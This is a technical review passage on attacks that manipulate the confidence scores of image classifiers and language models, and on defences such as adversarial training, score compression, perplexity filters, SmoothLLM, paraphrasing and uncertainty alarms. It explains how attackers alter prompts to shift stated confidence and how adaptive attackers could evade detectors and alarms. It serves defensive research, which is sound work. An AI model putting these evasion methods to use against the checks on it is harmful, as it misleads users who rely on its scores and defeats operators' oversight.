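Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to lower its loss on clean examples. Adversarial training attacks each batch of examples first, using the current weights, and then lowers the loss on the attacked versions:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[\, \max_{d(x,x') \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta; x', y) \right].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is usually cross-entropy. The attack takes several small steps that raise the loss, moving the image back inside the radius whenever a step takes it outside. Each step needs another pass through the network, so training takes several times as long.

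The inner attack in adversarial training is designed to cause wrong answers, so any protection for confidence is a side effect. Emde and colleagues showed that this protection is incomplete by attacking an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

Obadinma and colleagues replaced the inner attack in adversarial training with one that targets confidence. Their method, calibration attack adversarial training, makes two altered copies of each image, one that lowers the network's confidence and one that raises it, while keeping the predicted label the same. The network then learns from the sum of the losses on both copies.

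Emde and colleagues designed adversarial calibration training for smoothed classifiers. The network still minimises cross-entropy, but on images altered to make its calibration as bad as possible. One version uses the Brier score to measure calibration, so it can attack each image separately. The other uses the approximate certified calibration error, the solver's estimate of the worst ECE. Since ECE depends on how answers are grouped, this version has to attack the whole batch together, updating the images and the group assignments in turn. This takes about 3% longer than adversarial training for smoothed classifiers.

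They fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks that had already been through ordinary adversarial training. The table gives the approximate certified calibration error and the certified accuracy of the networks compared at each radius.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary adversarial training | Brier version | ECE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
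| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 52.1% | 47.1% |

The new training barely helps at small radii. At a radius of 1.0 it lowers the error by nine points to 47.1%, which is still far too high for anyone relying on the scores. The comparison also slightly favours the new methods, because each figure is the best among several networks and the new methods were tried with 16 settings for each starting network. But further ordinary adversarial training did not match them, so the gain is probably real. On ImageNet the gain shrank to 1–2%.

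### Rescaling the reported score

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $r_j$ for each label and converts the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number $T$ before the conversion:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{r_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/T}}.$$

The operator picks the temperature $T$ that minimises cross-entropy on held-out examples with known answers. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and one below 1 pushes the top probability towards 1. With two labels and logits of 2.2 and 0, the top probability is 0.90 at $T = 1$ and 0.75 at $T = 2$. Rescaling keeps the largest logit the largest, so the answer never changes.

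Obadinma and colleagues introduced compression scaling, which raises low confidence scores. They divide the confidence scale into 15 equal bins and map all the scores to the top three or four, using a temperature for each image that produces the new score. With three bins, no score can be below 0.8. A simple rule of this kind replaces a score $z$ with $0.8 + 0.2z$, so 0.5 becomes 0.90 and 0.9 becomes 0.98.

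Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, try to mislead the attacker instead. An attacker who sees only a model's scores often works by trial and error, making a small random change to the image and keeping it if it shrinks the margin, which is the gap between the top two logits. The model's answer changes when the margin reaches zero. The defence divides the range of margins into intervals of length 6 and reflects the true margin about the midpoint of its interval, so a true margin of 5 is reported as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. When a change shrinks the true margin, the attacker therefore sees the reported margin grow and discards the change. The defence also adjusts the reported logits so that the top probability stays close to its temperature-scaled value.

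On CIFAR-10, a network with this defence kept 80.59% accuracy after an attack of 2,500 queries per image, against 67.44% for the best earlier defence, adversarial training. Chen and colleagues designed the method to protect the network's answers, and they note that it does not improve worst-case robustness.

### Results under the maximum miscalibration attack

Obadinma and colleagues tested all of these defences, except Emde and colleagues' training method, against their own maximum miscalibration attack, which lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, with up to 1,000 attack steps per image and each pixel changed by at most 0.05 of its range.

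| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Calibration attack adversarial training | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| Adversarial Attack on Attackers | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Training on confidence attacks worked less well than ordinary adversarial training, both here and on the two other image collections tested with this network. But the ordinary version trained on changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, twice the radius of the test attack, and lost nine points of accuracy. The confidence version trained on changes of up to 0.05 and lost four points. The results therefore don't settle which inner attack is better.

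Heavier adversarial training makes confidence scores change less under attack but leaves them less well calibrated. Obadinma and colleagues also attacked three of the strongest networks on a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. One network's ECE rose only from 0.190 to 0.209 under attack, but it was already badly calibrated, and its accuracy was 0.622.

Temperature scaling improved calibration on clean images but made it slightly worse under attack. The operator chooses $T$ to correct the network's average error on clean images, where this network was overconfident, so $T$ was above 1. The attack shrinks the margin on right answers to near zero, and a temperature above 1 lowers their scores further. With two labels, an attacked margin of 0.4 gives a score of 0.60, and $T = 2$ lowers it to 0.55. A $T$ below 1 would raise the right answers' scores but also push the wrong answers' scores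 closer to 1, so no single temperature can correct both.

Fitting temperatures to attacked images did not help much either. Obadinma and colleagues tried a variant that learns from clean images and from images attacked to lower or raise confidence, then predicts a temperature for each new image from its internal features. The ECE after attack was 0.617. To do better, the method would have to recognise which images had been attacked and in which direction.

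A low ECE after an attack can also mean that the scores carry less information, as with a model that reports the same score for every answer. Compression scaling moves the scores closer together by squeezing them all into a narrow band. The comparison does not include AUROC, which would reveal the loss of information.

### What happens when the attacker raises confidence

Compression scaling assumes that a good classifier is nearly always right, so an attacker does the most damage by lowering its scores. That assumption fails for the ten yes-or-no answers from the start of the report, of which seven are correct. The table shows the effect of applying the rule $0.8 + 0.2z$ to their scores, assuming that each attack reaches its limit.

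| Attack | ECE, original scores | ECE, compressed scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Underconfidence (all scores to 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Overconfidence (all scores to 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.65 | 0.37 |

Compression helps only against the maximum miscalibration attack, and it makes the clean scores five times worse. It looks much better on an accurate model. If 97% of answers are right and an attacker lowers every score to 0.5, compression cuts the ECE from 0.47 to 0.07. On Caltech-101, a set of object photos where the ResNet was right 97% of the time, the measured ECE after this attack was 0.065 with compression and 0.397 with no defence.

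Compression does not undo an overconfidence attack, because a wrong answer raised to a confidence of 1 stays at 1. Obadinma and colleagues argue that raising confidence takes many queries, so most wrong answers will not reach 1. This protects only against an attacker with a limited number of queries. One who knows the network's weights, or is willing to wait, can raise confidence further.

An adaptive attacker does not need a new method, because compression keeps the scores in the same order, and any change that raises the original score also raises the compressed one. Suppose a gate accepts answers that score at least 0.8. With the rule above, every answer now passes, so the operator has to raise the threshold to 0.96. The gate then accepts the same answers as it would without compression, including any whose scores the attacker raised above the threshold.

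Language models fit the assumption poorly. *Position*, a 2026 paper that argues for training language models to be self-consistent, notes that these models are often systematically overconfident and that reinforcement learning can worsen their calibration. Raising their low scores would make them more overconfident.

### Attackers who know the misleading curve

An attacker who knows that *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* reverses the margin can keep the changes that increase the reported margin. Chen and colleagues therefore offer a second version, in which the reported margin rises and falls in a wave. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) beat that version in *Dashed Line Defense*. Their attack tries to lower the reported margin until it stops making progress, then tries to raise it, and keeps alternating. On ImageNet, the defended network's accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

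Their replacement cuts each interval into thin slices. The reported margin rises with the true margin in one slice and falls as the true margin rises in the next, so an attacker cannot tell which direction to push. Fu and colleagues report higher accuracy than earlier defences of this kind, even against adaptive attacks, but they too tested attacks on the answer rather than on the confidence.

A confidence attack is a different problem because it targets the reported score itself. Ignoring the adjustment to the top probability, the reflection turns a true margin of 5 into a reported margin of 1. An attacker who wants the model to look unsure can raise the true margin towards 6 to bring the reported margin close to 0. Ordinary trial-and-error search finds this change even if the attacker does not know a defence exists. The defence limits the damage at larger margins. A true margin of 7 is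 reported as 11, and small steps can lower the reported margin only to 6. This may explain why the ECE reached 0.225 rather than 0.606.

The defence also distorts scores for users who have not been attacked. A reported margin of 1 caps the top probability at 0.73, even if the network's original probability was 0.99, so the defence must balance misleading attackers against informing users. For a Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, Obadinma and colleagues measured a clean ECE of 0.106 with the defence and 0.064 without it.

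### Training language models on harmless rewording

Users phrase the same request in many ways, and a confidence score should not depend on the phrasing. Harmless rewording is an easier test than an attack because an attacker picks the wording that distorts the score most.

The closest work to stability training for confidence is on guard models, which are language models that output the probability that another model's reply is safe. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives the example of a guard that scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." at 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." at 0.41.

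They had a language model paraphrase each reply and discard the paraphrases that changed its meaning. They then chose one target score $\hat p$ for the whole set and fine-tuned the guard to minimise the average distance to it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |p_i - \hat p|.$$

This training needs no human labels, but its results depend on the target score. When the target was the mean score, the guards learned to label nearly everything safe, which made them consistent but less accurate. Pinneri and Louizos instead set the target near the main cluster of scores, away from outliers. For example, they use the 25th percentile when a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest.

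In the table, the flip rate is the share of replies for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict, averaged over three bands of the original score. The ECE figures come from BeaverTails, a set of replies with human safety labels.

| Guard model | Flip rate, before → after training | Original ECE | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, consistency training | ECE, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
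| LLaMA Guard 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.186 | 0.120 |
| LLaMA Guard 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 0.256 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.118 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 0.047 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 0.484 | 0.322 | 0.428 | 0.220 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 0.484 | 0.385 | 0.444 | 0.237 |

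Flip rates fell for all six guards, but consistency training on its own worsened the ECE of both Granite models, which were already well calibrated. Combining it with temperature scaling gave the lowest ECE for five of the six guards.

The flip rates probably overstate the benefit. Among replies that the guards confidently scored as safe, fewer than 1% had a flip even before training. The high averages come from the other two bands, which probably contained few replies, given original rates such as 83.33% and 60.00%. Results on unfamiliar styles, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, were mixed. For replies that LLaMA Guard 8B had confidently scored as safe, the flip rate in these styles rose from 6.5% to 10.0% after training. On a standard benchmark, only 64% of the sentence pairs that the paraphrase filter accepted had the same meaning. A stricter setting raised this to 92% but missed most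 of the true paraphrases.

Consistency across wordings may not carry over to new tasks. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from unseen tasks. One method added a penalty whenever two wordings of a question led to different output probabilities, which are used to compute token-probability confidence. For the Llama models, this gave the closest agreement between wordings on held-out examples of the training tasks, but the advantage disappeared on the unseen tasks. Training on varied wordings, one wording per batch, usually worked as well or better. With every method, the gap between the best and worst wording was still 40–57% of performance. Sadrieh and Štefánik measured answer quality, not calibration, so the effect on confidence scores is unknown.

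Operators can also reduce the effect of wording without training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that sampling answers to several paraphrases of a question improved calibration on question answering. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) measures stability much as Kim and Kang did, by comparing the scores of one fixed response across rewordings of the prompt. A defender could run the same test on a trained model.

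### Training language models against optimised attacks

An optimised attack searches for the wording that moves confidence most. One of Obadinma and Zhu's attacks deletes each word in turn to see which ones most affect the stated confidence, then replaces those with synonyms. Across two models, three question sets and four ways of asking for confidence, this lowered the confidence score on 29% of questions, by an average of 18.5 points where it worked. It also changed 22% of the answers that had been right, so its effect was not limited to confidence. Another attack starts from about 2,000 words related to uncertainty and evolves a string of words to add to the system prompt. The same string then lowers confidence on later questions.

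Nobody appears to have published a language model trained to keep its confidence stable under such attacks. Pinneri and Louizos state that their method addresses natural variation, not adversarial attacks. Existing adversarial training for language models protects other properties. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, train a model on worst-case paraphrases, represented as learned changes to its internal values and constrained to preserve meaning. This raised the model's win rate, a measure of answer quality, by 0.5 to 4 percentage points on its worst prompts. Zhang and Birrell (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, attack the embeddings during training and give more weight to the hardest examples, which makes the model less likely to produce harmful text.

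*ConfTuner* (2025) fine-tunes a model's verbalised confidence by penalising the squared distance between each possible percentage and correctness (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), weighted by the probability the model gives to that percentage. If a model puts 70% of its probability on "90%" and 30% on "50%", and its answer is wrong, the penalty is $0.7 \times 0.81 + 0.3 \times 0.25 \approx 0.64$. A defender could try fine-tuning with this penalty on prompts altered to make it as large as possible, which would be the language-model counterpart of the Brier version of adversarial calibration training. The attack would have to leave the correct answer unchanged, which is harder to ensure for words than for pixels. It would also have to push confidence both up and down, whereas Obadinma and Zhu's attacks only lower it.

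## Detecting manipulated prompts and rewriting them

An operator who cannot retrain a model can still inspect its inputs. A detector flags suspicious inputs so that the operator can refuse them or send them for human review. Purification rewrites an input to remove whatever an attacker added, and the model then answers the rewritten version. Neither method changes the model's weights, and many versions work for customers who can access a model only through a provider's interface.

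### Looking for unusual internal features

At each layer, an image classifier turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. Clean pictures of the same category get similar features, while pictures altered by an ordinary attack often get features that clean pictures rarely have. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors based on this difference against confidence attacks.

Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how an image's nearest neighbours spread out around it. The detector finds the $k$ clean images whose features are closest to those of the new image, sorts their distances from $r_1$ up to $r_k$, and computes

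$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

The number of points within a distance $r$ grows as $r^2$ on a flat sheet and as $r^3$ in a solid block. The formula estimates this exponent. Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an estimate of 1.4, and neighbours at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. A high value means the neighbours are all about equally far away, which tends to happen when an attack has pushed the image out of the region where clean images lie.

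Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features $f(x)$ lie from the centre $\mu_c$ of the nearest category, relative to the usual spread $\Sigma$ of features within a category. Its square is

$$\min_c \,(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c).$$

Suppose two features vary independently, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first feature adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds 25. The detector can therefore catch a small change in a direction where clean images hardly vary.

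Spectral detection uses the Fourier transform to split an image or a layer's features into patterns ranging from coarse, such as gradual changes in brightness, to fine, such as differences between neighbouring pixels. Photographs consist mostly of coarse patterns, and attack noise often adds fine ones.

All three methods usually train a small classifier on clean and attacked examples, so the defender needs samples of the attack in advance. The table gives results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. AUC is the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones, so 50% is chance.

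| Detector | Attacker's access | Ordinary attack | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Black-box | 90.1% | 54.2% | 63.9% | 54.5% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | White-box | 93.7% | 64.5% | 88.7% | 63.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | Black-box | 99.8% | 90.2% | 78.1% | 89.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | White-box | 99.3% | 83.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% |
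| Spectral | Black-box | 100% | 70.5% | 52.3% | 71.6% |
| Spectral | White-box | 100% | 74.9% | 94.2% | 64.8% |

Mahalanobis distance was the most robust, but the black-box underconfidence attack still reduced the share of images it classified correctly from 98.9% to 80.5%. The same attack reduced the spectral detector's AUC from 98.0% to 59.1% on Caltech-101 object photos and from 99.1% to 83.0% on German traffic signs.

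The overconfidence column needs a separate explanation. The black-box version stops once the label's score passes 0.99, and half of the CIFAR-100 images needed only one query. The network was already nearly certain about many of these images, so the attack probably changed them very little and left almost nothing to detect. The dangerous cases are wrong answers with middling scores, but an average over the whole test set mostly reflects other images.

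### Why an unchanged answer leaves a fainter trace

An ordinary attack that crosses the border into another category puts the image's features where clean images of either category are rare. An underconfidence attack stops just short of the border, where the features of ambiguous clean images also lie, so a detector strict enough to flag everything near the border would also flag clean images whose low confidence is justified. An overconfidence attack moves the features deeper into their own category, so the image can look more typical than the original.

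Obadinma and colleagues plotted the features and found that most images were jumbled close to the border after underconfidence attacks, while the categories were further apart after overconfidence attacks. They also mapped the parts of each picture that most influenced the network's decision. These maps hardly changed, especially after overconfidence attacks, so an operator who checks them to audit a model would probably miss the manipulation. None of the attacks in the table was designed to evade a detector, and one that was could be even harder to find.

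*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses a language model's internal features to detect jailbreaks, and notes that attackers can easily modify a prompt to get past a fixed defence that examines only the prompt's surface. But a jailbreak changes what the model does, much as an ordinary image attack changes the label. No published work appears to test feature-based detectors on prompts that change a language model's confidence but not its answer.

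### How stated confidence moves under attack

The main evidence on language models comes from Obadinma and Zhu, who tested several standard defences against their attacks on verbalised confidence. They mainly used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and repeated part of the work on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. The questions came from MedMCQA (a medical entrance exam), TruthfulQA (questions built around common misconceptions) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that need several steps of reasoning).

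The researchers asked the model for its confidence in four ways. In the first, it gave an answer and a percentage directly. In the second, it reasoned before giving both. In the third, it gave a percentage for every step of its reasoning, and the researchers combined these with a geometric mean. In the fourth, they sampled three reasoned answers and averaged the percentages.

Some attacks made small edits to the question, such as synonyms, typos, and swapped or deleted words, and kept the edits that lowered the stated confidence. The edited question had to stay at least 80% similar in meaning to the original, as measured automatically. Other attacks added text to the system prompt, either a string of odd words or readable sentences. The table gives averages over the three question sets and four ways of asking. The first two rows also average over Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5.

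| Attack | Scores lowered | Average fall in those scores | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word edits in the question | 42.5% | 17.6 points | 42.0% |
| Random word edits that must keep the answer | 39.0% | 18.5 points | None |
| Odd words in the system prompt, Llama-3-8B | 66.2% | 17.2 points | 55.9% |
| Odd words in the system prompt, GPT-3.5 | 41.9% | 3.1 points | 6.9% |
| Readable sentences in the system prompt, Llama-3-8B | 43.3% | 6.6 points | 7.2% |
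| Readable sentences in the system prompt, GPT-3.5 | 69.0% | 9.1 points | 6.5% |

Most of these are not pure confidence attacks. The edits to questions often also changed the answer, and the researchers stopped each attack when that happened. The second row is the exception and the most relevant result in the table, because requiring the answer to stay the same barely weakened the attack.

Only part of the damage in the third row comes from optimising the words. Twenty randomly chosen words about uncertainty changed 45.2% of Llama-3-8B's right answers but lowered its average confidence by only 0.3 points, compared with 10.3 for the optimised string. Nonsense in the system prompt disrupts a small model's answers even without optimisation, and optimisation mainly adds the drop in confidence.

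The readable sentences come closest to what a confidence attacker would want, because they changed few answers and also worked on new topics. Sentences optimised on TruthfulQA with GPT-3.5 also lowered the model's average confidence by 9.3 points on StrategyQA and 5.6 points on MedMCQA.

Random word edits also lowered the confidence scores of larger models, on 32.5% of questions for Llama-3-70B and 37.9% for GPT-4o, by an average of 13.2 and 11.1 points. The way of asking for confidence mattered more than model size. With GPT-3.5, the same edits lowered 9% to 19% of scores, depending on the question set, when the model stated its confidence directly, and 58.5% to 70.5% when it stated its confidence in every step.

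Verbalised confidence also changes little under some edits to the prompt, which matters for detection. Film reviews that earlier researchers had altered to cause mistakes cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 100% to about 86%, but its stated confidence fell by less than five points. Even when Obadinma and Zhu deleted most of the words in a question, average confidence changed by less than 15%. Phrases that directly asked the model to be more or less confident changed it a great deal. The readable sentences probably work because they amount to such an instruction.

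Obadinma and Zhu argue that attacks can raise confidence but have less room to do so, because the models already state high confidence. However, confidence of 60% in a wrong answer could still rise a lot, and nobody has tested these defences against attacks that raise confidence.

### Filtering suspicious prompts

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$ after reading the tokens before it, a text of $N$ tokens has

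$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

Odd strings of words have high perplexity, so a filter can reject any prompt above a perplexity threshold. Suppose a system prompt has 200 tokens with an average surprise, $-\ln p_i$, of 2, which gives a perplexity of 7.4. Twenty tokens of random words with a surprise of 8 each raise it to 12.7. Twenty tokens of ordinary prose with a surprise of 3 each raise it only to 8.1, which is easy to mistake for normal variation.

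Obadinma and Zhu set the filter's threshold just high enough to pass every clean prompt in their test. On Llama-3-8B, the filter caught between 86% and 100% of the harmful prompts that contained odd words, depending on the question set and way of asking. It caught between 0% and 74.5% of those written in readable sentences, averaging 26%. In most of the prompts it caught, the confidence had hardly fallen.

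They also tested the gibberish scanner from LLM-Guard, a toolkit of trained scanners. It caught 22% of manipulated prompts on average, but none in five of the nine combinations of question set and way of asking. In one combination it flagged 12.4% of clean prompts. For GPT-3.5, they asked GPT-4 whether each prompt contained gibberish or tried to encourage low confidence. On average, GPT-4 flagged 7% of the prompts in which the added sentences had lowered confidence and 4.7% of the clean ones. With per-step confidence on TruthfulQA, it flagged 6.4% of the prompts with lowered confidence and 18.7% of the clean ones.

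A stronger model might do better, but part of the difficulty would remain. The readable sentences are instructions to express doubt, defer when unsure and respond cautiously to unfamiliar material. A careful operator could write them in good faith, so the text alone does not prove an attack. The clean prompts also explain what a confidence level means, which may be why GPT-4 flagged some of them.

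The operator can detect edits to the system prompt much more simply, by comparing the prompt in use with a stored copy. This catches every edit and raises no false alarms, as long as the attacker cannot change the stored copy too. It does not work for users' questions, retrieved documents or worked examples from an outside database, because the operator has no trusted original of these.

A provider could also look for signs of an attacker searching for a manipulative prompt. By Obadinma and Zhu's formula, optimising one string of odd words takes at least 36,000 model calls, and optimising a readable string takes more than 100,000. But anyone can download Llama-3-8B and run the search where the provider can't see it.

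### Rewriting prompts

Paraphrasing is meant to break an attack by changing its wording. Obadinma and Zhu had GPT-3.5 rewrite the system prompt in under 200 words before the target model received it.

SmoothLLM instead changes characters at random. In their version, the defender makes five copies of the system prompt and replaces 10% of the characters in each with random ones. The model answers with each copy, and the defender reports the most common answer and the average of the five stated confidences. This resembles randomised smoothing but certifies nothing here, because Hoeffding's inequality with five copies and $\alpha = 0.001$ gives an error margin of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes are also light, since a six-letter word stays intact in 53% of copies and models can often read misspelled words.

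Both defences changed many scores on clean prompts, where there was nothing to repair. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B.

| Question set | How the model gives confidence | Paraphrasing: scores changed | Paraphrasing: average change | SmoothLLM: scores changed | SmoothLLM: average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | Directly | 52.5% | +24.8 | 79.0% | +14.4 |
| StrategyQA | After reasoning | 44.0% | −1.4 | 93.5% | −5.8 |
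| StrategyQA | Per step | 78.0% | +1.8 | 98.0% | +1.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Directly | 34.0% | +1.6 | 72.5% | +1.6 |
| TruthfulQA | After reasoning | 43.5% | −5.2 | 95.0% | −3.8 |
| TruthfulQA | Per step | 91.5% | −5.4 | 100% | +1.7 |
| MedMCQA | Directly | 44.0% | −0.5 | 71.5% | −5.2 |
| MedMCQA | After reasoning | 39.0% | −7.9 | 94.5% | −11.4 |
| MedMCQA | Per step | 92.0% | −6.5 | 99.5% | −1.2 |

Paraphrasing changed between 34% and 92% of the scores, and SmoothLLM changed between 71.5% and 100%. These shares overstate the effect because they count any change, however small. SmoothLLM averages the scores from five copies of the prompt, which will change almost every score a little. For example, a score of 90% becomes 89% if four copies still get 90% and the fifth gets 85%.

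The average change can also understate how much scores move. If one score rises by 20 points and another falls by 20, the average change is zero, although both scores may have crossed a threshold. An operator with a confidence gate instead needs to know the share of clean answers that cross the threshold in either direction.

The first row is unusual because Llama-3-8B's average stated confidence rose from 43.2% with the original prompt to 92.4% when it reasoned first. The original wording may have produced oddly low scores that almost any rewording would have raised.

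Obadinma and Zhu conclude that both defences are largely ineffective, but their figures allow a finer comparison. The attack's remaining effect is the average score without the readable sentences minus the average score with them, with the same defence applied to both. The table shows this effect averaged over the nine combinations, and the average absolute shift on clean prompts.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B: fall caused by the attack | Llama-3-8B: shift on clean prompts | GPT-3.5: fall caused by the attack | GPT-3.5: shift on clean prompts |
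|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9 points | 0 | 7.7 points | 0 |
| Paraphrasing | 8.7 points | 6.1 points | 2.5 points | 10.5 points |
| SmoothLLM | 1.9 points | 5.2 points | 3.4 points | 4.1 points |

SmoothLLM roughly halved the effect of the attack on both models. Paraphrasing cut it by two thirds on GPT-3.5 but more than doubled it on Llama-3-8B. In three of the four cases, however, the defence changed clean scores more than the attack changed undefended scores. SmoothLLM on GPT-3.5 had the best balance. It lowered clean scores by 2.1 to 5.7 points in all nine combinations, and an operator could correct most of this steady shift by recalibrating.

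The worst case was Llama-3-8B stating its confidence directly on MedMCQA. The attack alone lowered average confidence by 0.9 points, but after paraphrasing, the average for attacked prompts was 34.5 points below that for the original clean prompts. Part of the cause may be that when a reply contained no usable percentage, the researchers recorded the score of a random guess, which is 25% for four options. The system prompt contains the instructions for formatting the answer and the percentage, so a paraphrase that makes them less clear could produce many such replies.

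It would therefore be safer to rewrite only the untrusted text and keep the confidence instructions fixed. *Calibration Is Not Enough* supports this, reporting that verbalised confidence was more robust to rewording the prompt that asks for an answer (average robustness score 0.986) than to rewording the prompt that asks for the confidence (0.913). Models with 32 billion parameters or fewer were less robust. As with masking, this gives no protection when the attacker controls the confidence instructions.

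Paraphrasing is also weak against readable attacks, such as a sentence that urges caution, because a good paraphrase preserves the meaning that makes the attack work. DiffTextPure is less vulnerable because it randomly removes some of the words before rewriting the prompt.

### Adaptive attacks and newer models

Obadinma and Zhu optimised their attacks against undefended models. An attacker who knows about the paraphraser could run each candidate sentence through it during the search and keep those whose paraphrases still lower confidence.

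Khanmohammadi and colleagues tried purification and randomised smoothing on some of their models that answer questions about pictures. Smoothing seemed to work against an attack transferred from the undefended model, but failed against one designed to account for the smoothing.

The language models in these tests are old by late 2026, and there appears to be no published test of filters or rewriting against confidence attacks on current ones. The closest work, *Certainty robustness* (2026), measures how stable newer models are by challenging the answers of four, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama-4-Scout. Gemini 3 Pro kept its correct answers, corrected itself selectively and had well-calibrated confidence. Llama-4-Scout also reacted little to the challenges, but its accuracy was low and its confidence poorly calibrated. Some models with reasonable calibration still became very unstable under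 pressure, so a good calibration score does not show that a model resists manipulation. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) studies attacks on uncertainty estimates for reasoning models.

### Using the model's own uncertainty as an alarm

A defender can also look for signs of an attack in the model's output. *Injecting Falsehoods* (Fastowski, Prenkaj et al., 2025) studies an attacker who intercepts a user's question and alters it before it reaches the model. The attacker adds an instruction to answer wrongly after the question, or puts a false statement about the subject or an unrelated fact before it.

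The tests covered seven models, from Phi-3.5-mini to GPT-4o, and used questions that each model had answered correctly without interference. The instruction succeeded 55.3% of the time, the false statement 42.9% and the unrelated fact 26.3%.

For every answer, the researchers computed the average probability of its tokens, its perplexity, and an entropy that measures how widely the model spread its probability over the ten most likely tokens at each position. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the instruction raised GPT-4o-mini's entropy from 0.18 to 0.94 and lowered its average token probability from 0.95 to 0.75.

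They then trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to recognise attacked questions from these three numbers. Its average AUC over the seven models was 94.8% for the instruction, 86.7% for the false statement and 89% for the unrelated fact. A single classifier for all three attacks did worse, probably because each attack affects uncertainty differently. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, a false statement lowered Phi-3.5-mini's entropy from 0.35 to 0.26, while only 31.4% of its answers stayed correct. A rule that flags questions with high uncertainty would miss this attack.

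These attacks are meant to cause wrong answers. The alarm is much less useful against confidence attacks because it measures what the attacker controls. An overconfidence attacker wants low entropy and high token probabilities, which also make the input look clean. An underconfidence attacker may benefit from setting off the alarm, since a warning not to trust a correct answer achieves their goal.

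An attacker can avoid the alarm by constraining the search. If clean answers have an average entropy of 0.18 and the alarm goes off at 0.5, the attacker keeps only the changes that leave the entropy at 0.45 or below. The constraint limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because the threshold for sending an answer to a human may be lower than the alarm's. Fastowski and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attackers might learn to avoid the spikes in uncertainty, and suggest combining uncertainty with other signals. One candidate is the gap between a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities, which an attack on one of the two may widen.

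### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector can be hard to use if attacks are rare. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 80% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean prompts. Out of 100,000 prompts, 100 are attacks, and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean prompts, which is 4,995. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms are real, or 1.6%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts are attacks, and the detector flags a share $d$ of attacks and a share $f$ of clean prompts, then

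$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half of the alarms to be real, $f$ would have to fall to about 0.08%, or one false alarm in 1,250 clean prompts. Catching more attacks helps much less. If the detector caught every attack and still flagged 5% of clean prompts, only 2% of its alarms would be real.

The filters in Obadinma and Zhu's tests fall far short of this. At GPT-4's average rates, with 7% of attacks caught and 4.7% of clean prompts flagged, about 0.15% of alarms would be real, compared with 0.1% of prompts picked at random. The perplexity filter raised no false alarms on clean prompts, but the researchers had chosen its threshold to produce that result. Even if it raised none on 200 fresh prompts, its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, and with 26% of attacks caught, 1.7% of alarms would be real.

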